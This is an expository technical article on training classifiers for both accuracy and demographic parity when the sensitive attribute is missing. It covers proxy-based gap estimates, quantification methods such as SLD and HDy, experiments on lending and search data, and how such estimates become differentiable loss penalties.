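# Training for accuracy and group fairness together when sensitive attributes are unknown

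## Fairness losses and the missing attribute

Fairness-aware training fits a predictive model both to make few errors and to treat groups of people similarly when they differ in a characteristic such as race or sex. Researchers call that characteristic the sensitive attribute, written S. A common method adds a penalty for unequal treatment to the training loss, the number that training minimises. Because the penalty compares groups, computing it requires a record of each person's group. Many organisations lack this record and can only estimate the penalty.

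A bank wants to train a model to predict whether new applicants will repay a loan, using past borrowers' income, debts, occupation, address and repayment records. It also wants to approve similar shares of applicants from two groups. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) uses a bank of this kind as its running example, with S = 1 for African-American applicants and S = 0 for White applicants. If the bank knows each applicant's race, it can easily compare approval rates, but the comparison is difficult without that information.

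### Two fairness criteria and the mixed loss

The lender's model, a classifier, takes a person's recorded features x and returns a score f(x) between 0 and 1, the predicted probability of repayment. A cut-off turns the score into a yes/no decision: with a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves everyone whose score is at least 0.5. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for a loan that the borrower repays. The group gap is then

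Δ = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0),

the approval rate in group 1 minus the approval rate in group 0. Demographic parity is the requirement that Δ equal zero. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 400 from group 1 and 600 from group 0, and the lender approves 180 of the former and 420 of the latter. The rates are 45% and 70%, and Δ is −0.25.

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among people whose true outcome is positive, here those who would repay. The two criteria can conflict. If a smaller share of group 1 would repay, a lender that approves everyone who would repay and no one else satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity. Equal opportunity is also harder to measure in lending, because a lender learns about repayment only from the loans it made. Demographic parity does not require outcome data, and Fabris and colleagues centred their experiments on it.

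The mixed loss puts accuracy and the gap into one number:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · Δ²

The first term is the average prediction loss over the n people in the training data. For each person, ℓ is small when the score is close to the actual outcome and large when it is far off. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is −log f(x) for someone who repaid and −log(1 − f(x)) for someone who defaulted. The second term squares the gap between groups, so it treats an advantage for either group the same and penalizes a gap of 0.2 four times as much as a gap of 0.1. The penalty weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

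The weight λ can change which model training favors. Suppose one model has an average prediction loss of 0.40 and a gap of −0.20, and another has a loss of 0.42 and a gap of −0.05. At λ = 1 the totals are 0.440 and 0.4225, so training favors the second model, which has the smaller gap. At λ = 0.1 they are 0.404 and about 0.420, so training favors the first. The totals are equal at a λ of about 0.53.

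Two 2026 papers use losses of this form. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds the squared gap in average predicted probability between groups to the training loss. The weight on this term can be negative, so that training rewards a larger gap. The paper does this to produce models with a wide range of gaps, and it fits an auditing tool on 1,155 of them. *MIFair* (2026) uses a measure of unfairness based on mutual information, which it estimates by counting within each minibatch, the small sample of people that a training step processes.

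Both need to know everyone's group. The reason is plain once the approval rate in group 1 is written out as a sum over people:

Σᵢ sᵢ ŷᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else, and it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The prediction loss contains no sᵢ, so the lender can compute it from its own files. The penalty requires sᵢ, but the files show only that 600 of 1,000 applicants were approved. Even if the lender also knew that 400 applicants belonged to group 1, the gap could, whatever the value of λ, lie anywhere between −1, if every member of group 1 was refused, and +0.67, if every member was approved.

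The lender could compare the groups' approval rates if it knew how many approved applicants belong to group 1 (180 in the example) and how many refused applicants do (220). It does not have to know which applicants those are, so methods that estimate group proportions can work without labelling each person correctly.

### Leaving the attribute out of the inputs

A model that never receives S can still treat groups differently, because other features carry the same information. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*, give the standard example: a zip code can stand in for race because people of the same origin tend to live in the same neighbourhoods. Sharma (2026), an author at the US lender Upstart, adds surnames and occupations in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, and notes that the length of a credit history can stand in for age.

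Suppose 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in district A, and a model approves everyone in district B and half of the applicants in A. Group 1's approval rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and group 0's is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. The gap is −0.3, even though S is not an input to the model.

A feature can reveal some people's group membership without tracking the group closely overall. Sharma gives the example of a yes/no variable that is 0 for every non-member and 1 for only some members. Its average association with the group may be weak, but everyone with a value of 1 is a member, and a flexible model can single out exactly those people.

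The effect appears in tests by Fabris and colleagues, where a logistic regression that used only non-sensitive features had an average gap of 0.158. A decision tree trained for accuracy and demographic parity together, with access to S during training but not prediction, had a gap of 0.017. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) has a more recent example on the Adult data, a standard set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Sex defines the groups but is not a model input. As the weight on a fairness penalty rises from 0 to 2, the difference between the groups' positive prediction rates shrinks step by step. Most of the reduction comes before the largest weight, and accuracy on new data changes comparatively slowly.

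In both cases the developers used S to train the model, but the finished model did not use it. This distinction matters legally in lending. Sharma explains that anti-discrimination law separates disparate treatment (using a protected attribute or a proxy for it to make decisions) from disparate impact (a neutral-looking process with unequal results). A lender that deletes S from its files reduces its risk of disparate treatment but can no longer see its disparate impact.

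### Four data situations

Kenfack and colleagues sort research on the problem by whether the attribute is missing, noisy, private, or available only through a proxy. For someone about to train a model, sorting it by the data they have is more practical.

**A separate auxiliary set.** The lender's main files lack S, but the lender also has a small dataset of other people that records S, perhaps from a voluntary survey. People who answer such a survey are rarely a random sample of applicants, so group shares in the auxiliary set can differ a good deal from those in the main data. Fabris and colleagues study this situation. In one of their test protocols, the auxiliary set has 1,000 people, half accepted by the classifier and half rejected. The auxiliary set in their formulation contains features and S but no outcomes, which is enough to estimate the demographic parity gap. Equal opportunity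 also requires outcomes, and combining them with S from a different set of people requires a further assumption about how the two relate.

**S for a small part of the training data.** Kenfack and colleagues mention credit card applications on which the demographic questions are optional. In this case, the people with a recorded S also have recorded outcomes, so the developer can compute either criterion for them directly. The simplest way to train is to include everyone else in the prediction loss only. *FairSplit* (2026) tests this on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Training without any fairness term left a demographic parity gap of 52.8. With the fairness method, the gap was 21.8 when 10% of the S labels were removed, 28.0 when 30% were removed, 36.7 at 50%, and 46.5 at 70%, by which point most of the benefit was gone. A lender with S for only one applicant in twenty therefore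 has good reason to estimate group membership for the rest instead of leaving them out of the fairness penalty.

US lenders often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census statistics to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. The lender doesn't need to collect any more data, but it has no true labels for its own applicants to check the probabilities against. According to Fabris and colleagues, BISG's developers built it to measure health care disparities across populations, and others later used it to identify individuals who might be owed money in settlements with car lenders.

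**No group data.** Without group labels or a usable proxy, training cannot target the gap between groups. It can only protect the people the model serves worst, whoever they are.

With an auxiliary set or partial labels, the developer can fit an attribute predictor π(x), which estimates the probability that a person with features x belongs to group 1. An outside proxy such as BISG is an attribute predictor that someone else has already fitted.

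### Why the attribute is missing

Sensitive attributes are often missing because the developer never asked for them. Fabris and colleagues give as reasons laws that forbid collecting the data in some domains, a general preference for holding as little personal data as possible, and fear of bad press. People also decline to answer. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) cite a figure that 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta, and note that job applicants may withhold their gender in fields dominated by the other sex.

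The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs and trade union membership, among other things. Sex and age are not on that list, so the obstacle is greatest for race. Since July 2026, an explicit exception in Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the article. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the purpose, and the provider must secure the data, limit their re-use and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the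 legal basis now covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, and that legislators restored the word "strictly" after the Commission had proposed to drop it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives December 2027 as the start of the main duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. The exception seems unlikely to make estimation redundant. A lender that has deleted its group data will lack them when it next retrains the model, and as estimates from other data improve, it may become harder to argue that collecting S is strictly necessary.

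Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires creditors to ensure fairness without collecting or using an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages have long been an exception, with lenders recording race and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. For other loans, lenders infer the missing attributes. Sharma wrote in November 2026 that lenders rarely observe protected attributes and usually impute them, and that the common tools are BISG and a variant that adds first names.

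### Where the proposal comes from

Fabris and colleagues use quantification to audit models rather than train them. Quantification is a branch of machine learning that estimates what share of a group belongs to a class, rather than classifying each person. A quantifier can estimate the share accurately even if the classifier inside it is poor at classifying individuals. Fabris and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a tool that cannot reliably guess one person's race is harder to misuse. In the paper's last paragraph, they suggest as future work that developers could optimise mixed losses without knowing S, with the quantifiers "providing fairness estimates at each iteration". They report no experiment on this.

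As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. In a follow-up that includes all four original authors, *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) extend the estimators to search rankings and to more than two groups, but they still only measure fairness. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) trains on data without S by predicting each person's attribute, then imposes the fairness constraint only on people whose attribute it can predict with low uncertainty. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) update a fairness estimator as training changes the model, and one of their two algorithms differentiates through those updates. However, they know the sensitive attribute, and their models predict a quantity instead of a yes or no.

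The closest evidence in the original paper is the test on the decision tree trained for demographic parity. Several of the quantifiers estimated its gap with low error, so training a model for fairness does not by itself make them inaccurate. But the tree was trained using the true S, so its training did not reward exploiting a quantifier's errors, whereas training against the quantifier's own output does so at every step.

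Refitting the quantifiers is also a practical obstacle. The best results came from fitting one quantifier on the auxiliary people whom the classifier accepts and another on those it rejects, and Fabris and colleagues point out that both need refitting whenever the classifier changes. This is a small task when auditing a finished model, but during training the classifier changes thousands of times. Jaenich and colleagues reduced the computation needed for rankings, where every new search query poses a similar problem. They train the attribute classifier, which takes more computation, once in advance, and relearn only a(n) correction to its counts for each query. This approach has not been tested inside a training loop.

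## Estimating the gap between groups without individual labels

With an attribute predictor π(x), the lender has a probability for each applicant but no labels. It can turn these probabilities into an estimate of the group gap in two simple ways. The threshold estimate assigns each applicant to the likelier group and then treats the assignments as true. Write kᵢ = 1 if π(xᵢ) is above 0.5 and kᵢ = 0 otherwise. The estimate is

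Δ_T = Σᵢ kᵢ ŷᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ − Σᵢ (1 − kᵢ) ŷᵢ / Σᵢ (1 − kᵢ)

The weighted estimate counts each applicant in both groups, in proportion to the probabilities:

Δ_W = Σᵢ πᵢ ŷᵢ / Σᵢ πᵢ − Σᵢ (1 − πᵢ) ŷᵢ / Σᵢ (1 − πᵢ)

An applicant with π = 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a person in group 1 and 0.4 of a person in group 0.

Suppose there are four equally common types of applicant, such as residents of four districts, and π depends only on the type. The lender also looks at income and debts, so it approves some applicants of every type.

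| Type | π | Approval rate | Threshold assigns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | group 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | group 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | group 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | group 0 |

The threshold estimate gives group 1 an approval rate of (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.30 and group 0 a rate of (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.70, so the gap is −0.40. For the weighted estimate, the probabilities of belonging to group 1 add up to 2.0, and the approved part of that total is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76. Group 1's rate is 0.76/2.0 = 0.38. The same calculation for group 0 gives 1.24/2.0 = 0.62, so the gap is −0.24.

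If the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each type, −0.24 is the true gap and hard assignment exaggerates it. A quarter of group 1 belongs to types 3 and 4, which the threshold assigns to group 0. The lender approves 68% of these people, but only 28% of the group 1 members in types 1 and 2. Hard assignment therefore takes the members with the higher approval rate out of group 1 and adds the group 0 members of types 1 and 2, whose approval rate is only 36%. This lowers group 1's apparent approval rate and raises group 0's.

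### When the two estimates go wrong

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) proposed the weighted estimate and worked out the errors of both estimates. US regulators had used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics had pointed to studies in which such estimates overstated racial gaps, but nobody had explained why this happened.

The weighted estimate has a single source of error in large samples, provided that the probabilities themselves are correct. It goes wrong when the lender treats the two groups differently among people who look the same to the attribute predictor. Write z for the information that π uses and p for group 1's share of all applicants. Combining the formulas that Chen and colleagues derive for each group's rate gives

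Δ_W − Δ = −E[Cov(S, Ŷ | z)] / (p(1 − p))

The covariance is negative if the lender approves members of group 1 less often than members of group 0 with the same z. Suppose that in each of the four types above, group 1's approval rate is 10 percentage points below group 0's, but the type's overall rate is unchanged. The average covariance is then −0.0175 and p is 0.5, so the error is +0.07. The weighted estimate is still −0.24, but the true gap is −0.31.

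This error disappears if π uses every feature that the classifier uses. The decision is then fixed once z is known, so it cannot also vary with group membership. A lender meets this condition if it fits its own attribute predictor on the classifier's inputs. BISG does not meet it, because it uses only surname and address.

A second source of error in the threshold estimate is that approval rates differ between places where different groups live. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 members of the advantaged group and 30 of the other group, and the low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. If a lender approves everyone in the first and no one in the second, the true gap is 40 points. The weighted estimate is also 40, but the threshold estimate is 100. In a variant, the lender favours the disadvantaged group by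 10 points within each neighbourhood but approves far more people in the richer one. The true gap is then 10 points in favour of the advantaged group, while the threshold estimate is 46 and the weighted estimate is about 18.

To see which errors dominate in practice, they used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record race. They predicted race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. The threshold estimate overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The weighted estimate understated them, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, the threshold estimate could be too high or too low, and the weighted estimate was only slightly too low.

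Regulators and researchers often assign people to a group only when the probability of membership is high, and drop everyone else. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants dropped from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cut-off is better, because two opposing errors happened to offset each other more at 0.5 in these data and need not do so elsewhere. The weighted estimate is easier to interpret because a lender that knows which group fares better within neighbourhoods also knows the direction of the estimate's error.

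### From group shares to the gap

Both estimates start from individual probabilities, but Bayes' rule shows that group shares are enough to calculate the gap:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) = P(S = 1 | Ŷ = 1) · P(Ŷ = 1) / P(S = 1)

The lender knows its overall approval rate, P(Ŷ = 1), which we can call A. Let a be group 1's share of the approved applicants and r its share of the refused applicants. Group 1's share of everyone is then aA + r(1 − A), and the two approval rates are

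group 1: aA / (aA + r(1 − A))

group 0: (1 − a)A / ((1 − a)A + (1 − r)(1 − A))

The only unknowns are a and r. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, A = 0.6, a = 180/600 = 0.30 and r = 220/400 = 0.55, so the formulas give approval rates of 45% and 70%. The same method works for equal opportunity if the lender compares shares among people who would repay, but the lender must also know who would repay.

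*Measuring Fairness under Unawareness via Quantification*, a short workshop paper by Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, skips the last step and defines disparity by comparing a with r directly. The difference r − a is zero exactly when the group gap is zero, but its size can be quite different. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the approval rate is 5% in group 1 and 15% in the other. The gap is −0.10, but group 1 makes up 25% of the approved and about 53% of the refused, so r − a is about 0.28.

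### How quantifiers estimate a share

Fabris and colleagues compare several quantifiers that can estimate a and r, and a small example is enough to show how each one works.

Suppose π relies on one yes/no feature, which 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have. The auxiliary set contains equal numbers from each group, so people with the feature receive π = 0.8 and people without it receive π = 0.2. Only 20% of the approved applicants belong to group 1, so 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the approved applicants have the feature.

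Classify-and-count assigns each person a group label and counts the labels. It labels everyone who has the feature as group 1, so it estimates that group's share as 0.32 when the true share is 0.20. Applying it to both the approved and the refused applicants gives the threshold estimate of the gap.

Probabilistic classify-and-count averages the probabilities instead, which gives 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.392. This estimate is even less accurate, because the values of π still reflect an auxiliary set in which half the people belonged to group 1. The average would be correct if the approved applicants had the same group shares as the auxiliary set. Fabris and colleagues prove that probabilistic classify-and-count produces the weighted estimate.

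Adjusted classify-and-count corrects the count for the predictor's known mistakes. Its true positive rate, tpr, is the fraction of group 1 members whom it labels as group 1. Its false positive rate, fpr, is the fraction of group 0 members whom it also labels as group 1. If the true share is p, the predictor will label a fraction p · tpr + (1 − p) · fpr as group 1. Solving for p gives

p = (count − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

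In the example, this is (0.32 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.20, the true share. The lender estimates tpr and fpr by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the predictor on part of the auxiliary set and testing it on the rest.

The adjustment also works with probabilities. The average probability, 0.392, replaces the count. The average π among group 1 members of the auxiliary set (0.68) replaces tpr, and the average among group 0 members (0.32) replaces fpr. The result is again 0.20.

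SLD, named after its proposers' initials, updates the probabilities themselves. Its first guess at group 1's share is the average probability, 0.392. This is lower than the auxiliary share of 0.5, so everyone's probability of belonging to group 1 should fall. SLD multiplies each person's probability of being in group 1 by 0.392/0.5 and in group 0 by 0.608/0.5, then rescales the two to add up to 1. For a person with the feature, π falls from 0.8 to 0.72. The average of the new probabilities, 0.325, becomes the next guess. Further rounds, each starting from the original probabilities, give 0.284 and 0.257, and the estimate settles at 0.20.

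HDy uses the whole distribution of probabilities. In the auxiliary set, 80% of group 1 has π = 0.8 and 20% has π = 0.2, and for group 0 the percentages are reversed. HDy mixes these two distributions in different proportions to find the mixture closest to the distribution among the approved applicants. When 20% of the mixture comes from group 1, 32% of people in it have π = 0.8, the same share as among the approved applicants. With real data no mixture matches exactly, so HDy selects the one with the smallest Hellinger distance, a measure based on the differences between the square roots of the frequencies in each bin.

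The last four methods give the right answer here because only the group shares changed, while the distribution of features within each group stayed the same. Under this kind of change, called prior probability shift, the two adjusted methods and SLD approach the true share as the samples grow.

### What the adjustment does to the gap

Suppose the lender approves half of all applicants, and the predictor labels 40% of the approved and 50% of the refused as group 1. Without correcting for the predictor's errors, the approval rates are 0.40/0.90 = 44.4% in group 1 and 0.60/1.10 = 54.5% in group 0, a gap of about −0.10. Now suppose the predictor's true positive rate (tpr) is 0.8 and its false positive rate (fpr) is 0.2. The adjusted group 1 shares are (0.4 − 0.2)/0.6 = 33.3% of the approved and (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6 = 50% of the refused. The approval rates become 40% in group 1 and 57.1% in group 0,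 and the gap is about −0.17.

So hard labels can also understate the gap. In this case the predictor makes mistakes equally often among approved and refused applicants, which mixes the two groups and brings their estimated approval rates closer together. In the four-type example, the predictor instead mislabels mainly the group 1 members whom the lender is likely to approve and the group 0 members whom it is likely to refuse, which pushes the rates apart.

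The same example also shows that an adjustment can make the estimate worse. The predictor labels 30% of the approved and 70% of the refused as group 1, when the true shares are 38% and 62%. Across all applicants, tpr is 0.75 and fpr is 0.25. Adjusting both sets with these rates gives shares of 10% and 90% and a gap of −0.80, much worse than the unadjusted −0.40, because the error rates differ too much between the sets. Among approved applicants, tpr is about 0.55 and fpr about 0.15, while among refused applicants they are about 0.87 and 0.42. Using each set's own rates gives the true shares and the true gap of −0.24.

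Fabris and colleagues found the same thing in their data when they replaced the two decision-specific quantifiers with a single one fitted on the whole auxiliary set. SLD and the probabilistic adjusted method became clearly less accurate, and their corrected shares were sometimes less accurate than those from plain counting. The accuracy of probabilistic classify-and-count hardly changed. It was slightly better with one quantifier when the auxiliary set was small, since splitting a small set leaves little data to fit each quantifier.

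### Tests on three datasets

The experiments of Fabris and colleagues, published in final form in 2023, include more than 700,000 estimates of the gap. They used three datasets: Adult (45,222 people), COMPAS (5,278 criminal defendants from Florida) and CreditCard (30,000 customers of a Taiwanese bank). The sensitive attribute was race in COMPAS and sex in the other two. Each test split a dataset into three equal parts. One part trained the classifier, one served as the auxiliary set, and one was the target data, on which the quantifiers estimated the gap.

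They ran five protocols. Two created a shift between the auxiliary set and the target data by changing the group shares among approved or refused people in one of them. Another reduced the auxiliary set to as few as 1,000 people. The remaining two altered the link between group and outcome in the classifier's training data, one by selecting people and the other by flipping outcomes. The last three protocols created no shift between the auxiliary set and the target data.

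The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated gap, where 0.10 means ten percentage points. The columns marked "shift" come from changing the target data, and those marked "none" come from varying the size of the auxiliary set. The last row is a baseline that ignores the target data and assumes the same group shares as in the auxiliary set.

| Method | Adult, shift | COMPAS, shift | CreditCard, shift | Adult, none | COMPAS, none | CreditCard, none |
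|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify-and-count (threshold) | 0.382 | 0.541 | 0.345 | 0.120 | 0.353 | 0.177 |
| Probabilistic count (weighted) | 0.299 | 0.337 | 0.325 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| Adjusted count | 0.103 | 0.495 | 0.341 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.337 |
| Probabilistic adjusted count | 0.061 | 0.252 | 0.259 | 0.055 | 0.265 | 0.299 |
| SLD | 0.055 | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.025 | 0.135 | 0.053 |
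| HDy | 0.110 | 0.267 | 0.251 | 0.047 | 0.108 | 0.057 |
| Auxiliary shares | 0.397 | 0.349 | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.016 |

Without a shift, the weighted estimate and the baseline are both very accurate. If the auxiliary set resembles the lender's applicants, the lender can measure the gap by running its classifier on that set, where it knows S. Quantifiers are useful when the two populations differ.

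Fabris and colleagues cite a field study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and African-American patients were less comfortable than white patients on average. A voluntary survey in such a setting will contain too few members of some groups. When group proportions shifted, the weighted estimate of the gap was off by about 0.3 on all three datasets, while SLD had the lowest error on each.

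SLD's errors were still large on two of the datasets. Its estimate fell within 0.1 of the true gap 85% of the time on Adult, but only 39% of the time on COMPAS and 33% on CreditCard, where the features predict group membership less well. The shifts were also extreme, with Group 1's share of the approved or refused people ranging from 0 to 100%. On Adult, the true gap varied from −0.7 to 0.9, compared with about 0.3 in the auxiliary set. A lender would probably face smaller shifts and smaller errors.

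The adjusted methods lost the most accuracy when the auxiliary set was small. In one protocol, with 1,000 auxiliary people and a true gap of 0.3 on Adult, the adjusted count produced estimates as extreme as −1 and +1. This happens because the formula divides by tpr − fpr. An error of one point in the count becomes an error of 1.7 points in the share when the rates are 0.8 and 0.2, and ten points when they are 0.55 and 0.45. The lender must also estimate both rates from few people.

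SLD depends on good probabilities from the attribute predictor, which was logistic regression in the results above. Fabris and colleagues repeated the tests with a support vector machine, whose scores have to be converted into probabilities in a separate step. On CreditCard, with a shift in the auxiliary set, SLD's error rose from 0.171 to 0.445, more than twice the weighted estimate's error.

Results from the flipped-outcome protocol support the earlier finding about hard labels. The threshold estimate exaggerated both negative and positive gaps, and its error grew with the size of the true gap. The other methods did not show this pattern.

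Results under the two shift protocols may overstate how well the adjusted methods and SLD work in practice. Fabris and colleagues created the shifts by drawing people at random within each group and decision, which is the kind of change these methods assume. A real survey can violate this assumption. If wealthier members of group 1 are more likely to answer, the auxiliary set will misrepresent the characteristics of group 1 members as well as their number. The estimates of tpr and fpr will then be wrong for the lender's applicants, however large the survey is.

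### Accurate shares and poor individual guesses

In the adjustment example above, a third of the approved applicants whom the predictor labels as group 1 actually belong to group 0. The adjusted share is still exact because the formula depends on how often the predictor is wrong, not on which applicants it mislabels.

To check how easily someone could misuse a quantifier to label individuals, Fabris and colleagues compared each method's error in estimating shares on the Adult dataset with the accuracy of its individual labels. The probabilistic adjusted method estimated shares well, but it left the underlying classifier unchanged, so its guesses about individuals were no better than those of classify-and-count. Under some shifts they were worse than random.

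With SLD, estimating a group's share is less separate from guessing who belongs to it, because the updated probabilities also improve the individual guesses. But when group 1 was rare in the target data, SLD labelled very few people as members and missed most of the real ones, even though its estimate of the group's share remained accurate.

These results do not guarantee privacy. The individual guesses were poor because the features were weakly informative or the populations had shifted. With features that reveal group membership more clearly, the same predictor would also infer individuals' groups accurately. Fabris and colleagues leave it to future work to design quantifiers that are deliberately bad at classifying individuals and to set formal limits on what such tools can reveal.

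### Extending the method to search rankings

Jaenich and colleagues extend the approach to search rankings, where they ask whether the top results contain the right share of each group. In one of their examples, a recruiter's search returns 100 candidates. A classifier labels 40 of them as belonging to a minority group when the true number is 30, so the search engine appears to give the minority more visibility than it does.

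The usual adjustment fails for search results because they are mostly relevant to the query, while the labelled items are mostly irrelevant, and the classifier may make different mistakes on each. Jaenich and colleagues run the same query on a pool of labelled items and estimate the classifier's error rates from the top results. Splitting the auxiliary set by the lender's decision serves the same purpose for loans.

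With more than two groups, a single tpr and fpr are not enough, so a matrix M replaces them. Each column of M is the classifier's average output for members of one group. If t is the average output over the search results, the group shares p are the solution of t = Mp, or the closest fit when no exact solution exists. A newer method, KDEy, replaces the averages with smooth curves of the predicted probabilities and finds the mixture of curves that best fits the results.

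The tests used 6.5 million Wikipedia articles and 97 queries, with a pool of 10,000 labelled articles in the main comparison. The attributes were geographic location, gender and the age of the topic. The fairness measure compares group shares at several depths of the ranking with the shares among all relevant articles, and gives more weight to the top. KDEy's average error was 0.132 for location, 0.037 for gender and 0.129 for age of topic, compared with 0.212, 0.068 and 0.173 for classify-and-count. When the researchers reduced each attribute to two groups, KDEy still had lower error than classify-and-count, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that the classifier was already accurate enough to leave little to correct.

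The probabilistic adjusted method estimated group shares better than classify-and-count, but it was worse at estimating the fairness measure for location (an error of 0.298) and age of topic (0.285). The two rankings can differ because errors in group shares are measured relative to the size of each group, which gives small groups more weight than the fairness measure does.

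## Turning the estimate into a loss term

Training adjusts a model's parameters using the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. The group gap has no useful gradient when the lender computes it from yes/no decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, raising an applicant's score from 0.41 to 0.42 leaves the applicant refused and the gap unchanged. The gradient is zero except when a score is exactly at the cut-off, where the decision jumps and the gradient is undefined. Training with Δ² as the only loss term would therefore never change the model.

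The usual solution is to replace each decision with the score f(x), so that any change in a score changes the group averages a little. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) interprets the score as a probability of approval. If a lender approved each applicant at random with probability f(x), a group's average score would be its expected approval rate. Real lenders apply a cut-off instead, which causes a problem discussed later in this section.

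### The weighted estimate as a sum of scores

Suppose the lender fits the attribute predictor π once and then leaves it alone. With scores in place of decisions, the weighted estimate becomes

Δ_W = Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ), where wᵢ = πᵢ / Σⱼ πⱼ − (1 − πᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

The weights depend on π but not on the lender's model, so they stay the same throughout training. If the lender knew everyone's group, it would use the same formula with sᵢ in place of πᵢ.

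If p is the average of π over the n applicants, the weights simplify to wᵢ = (πᵢ − p) / (n p(1 − p)). An applicant's weight is positive if πᵢ is above p, even if πᵢ is below 0.5. For example, when group 1 makes up a tenth of applicants, someone with π = 0.3 counts towards group 1's side of the gap. The weights add up to zero, so raising every score by the same amount does not change the gap.

The slope of the penalty λΔ_W² with respect to person i's score is 2λΔ_W wᵢ. In the four-type example, suppose each type has a score equal to its earlier approval rate. The gap is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.24, as before. A gradient step subtracts the slope times a step size, so if the step size times λ is 1, each score changes by −2 × (−0.24) × wᵢ = 0.48wᵢ.

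| Type | π | Weight | Score before | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.192 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.048 | 0.448 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.096 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.144 | 0.656 |

The gap shrinks from −0.24 to −0.096, and the average score stays at 0.5. In general, a step multiplies the gap by 1 − 2 × (step size × λ) × Σwᵢ². The squared weights sum to 0.30 here, so the factor is 0.4. If step size × λ were about 1.67, a single step would close the gap. Above 3.33, the gap would change sign and grow with every step, so a larger λ requires smaller steps.

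In a real model the scores share parameters, so training cannot move them independently. The penalty's slope with respect to a parameter θ is the sum of 2λΔ_W wᵢ · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ over all people. Training on the prediction loss already requires these derivatives, so, as Buyl and colleagues point out, the extra computation for the penalty does not depend on how complex the model is.

### How the prediction loss pushes back

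Suppose the original scores were accurate, so that 20% of type 1 applicants would repay, 40% of type 2, and so on. The prediction loss then starts with a slope of zero, so the penalty alone determines the first step. That step makes the scores inaccurate. For a type with repayment rate q and score f, the slope of the average cross-entropy over the four types is (f − q) / (4f(1 − f)), which is now 0.20 for type 1. At λ = 1, the slope of the penalty for type 1 has shrunk to −0.08, so the next step brings the score back down.

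Training converges where the two slopes cancel for every type. At λ = 1, the scores at that point are about 0.31, 0.43, 0.54 and 0.72, and the gap is −0.16. At λ = 10, the gap is about −0.035.

These adjustments have the same form as the best possible decision rule. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that minimises a weighted error rate combined with a penalty on the signed gap. When S is not an input and the criterion is demographic parity, the rule approves people whose probability of a positive outcome exceeds a personal cut-off. This is the usual cut-off plus λ times the difference between the person's probability of belonging to the favoured group and a base rate. The rule therefore uses S only through π, which a lender without S can estimate.

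### Squared, absolute and ratio penalties

The slope of a squared penalty shrinks toward zero as the gap closes, so the prediction loss always keeps the gap from closing completely. An absolute penalty, λ|Δ|, has a slope of the same size however small the gap is. In the four-type example, the absolute penalty closes the gap completely once λ exceeds about 0.81, whereas the squared penalty leaves a gap even at λ = 10.

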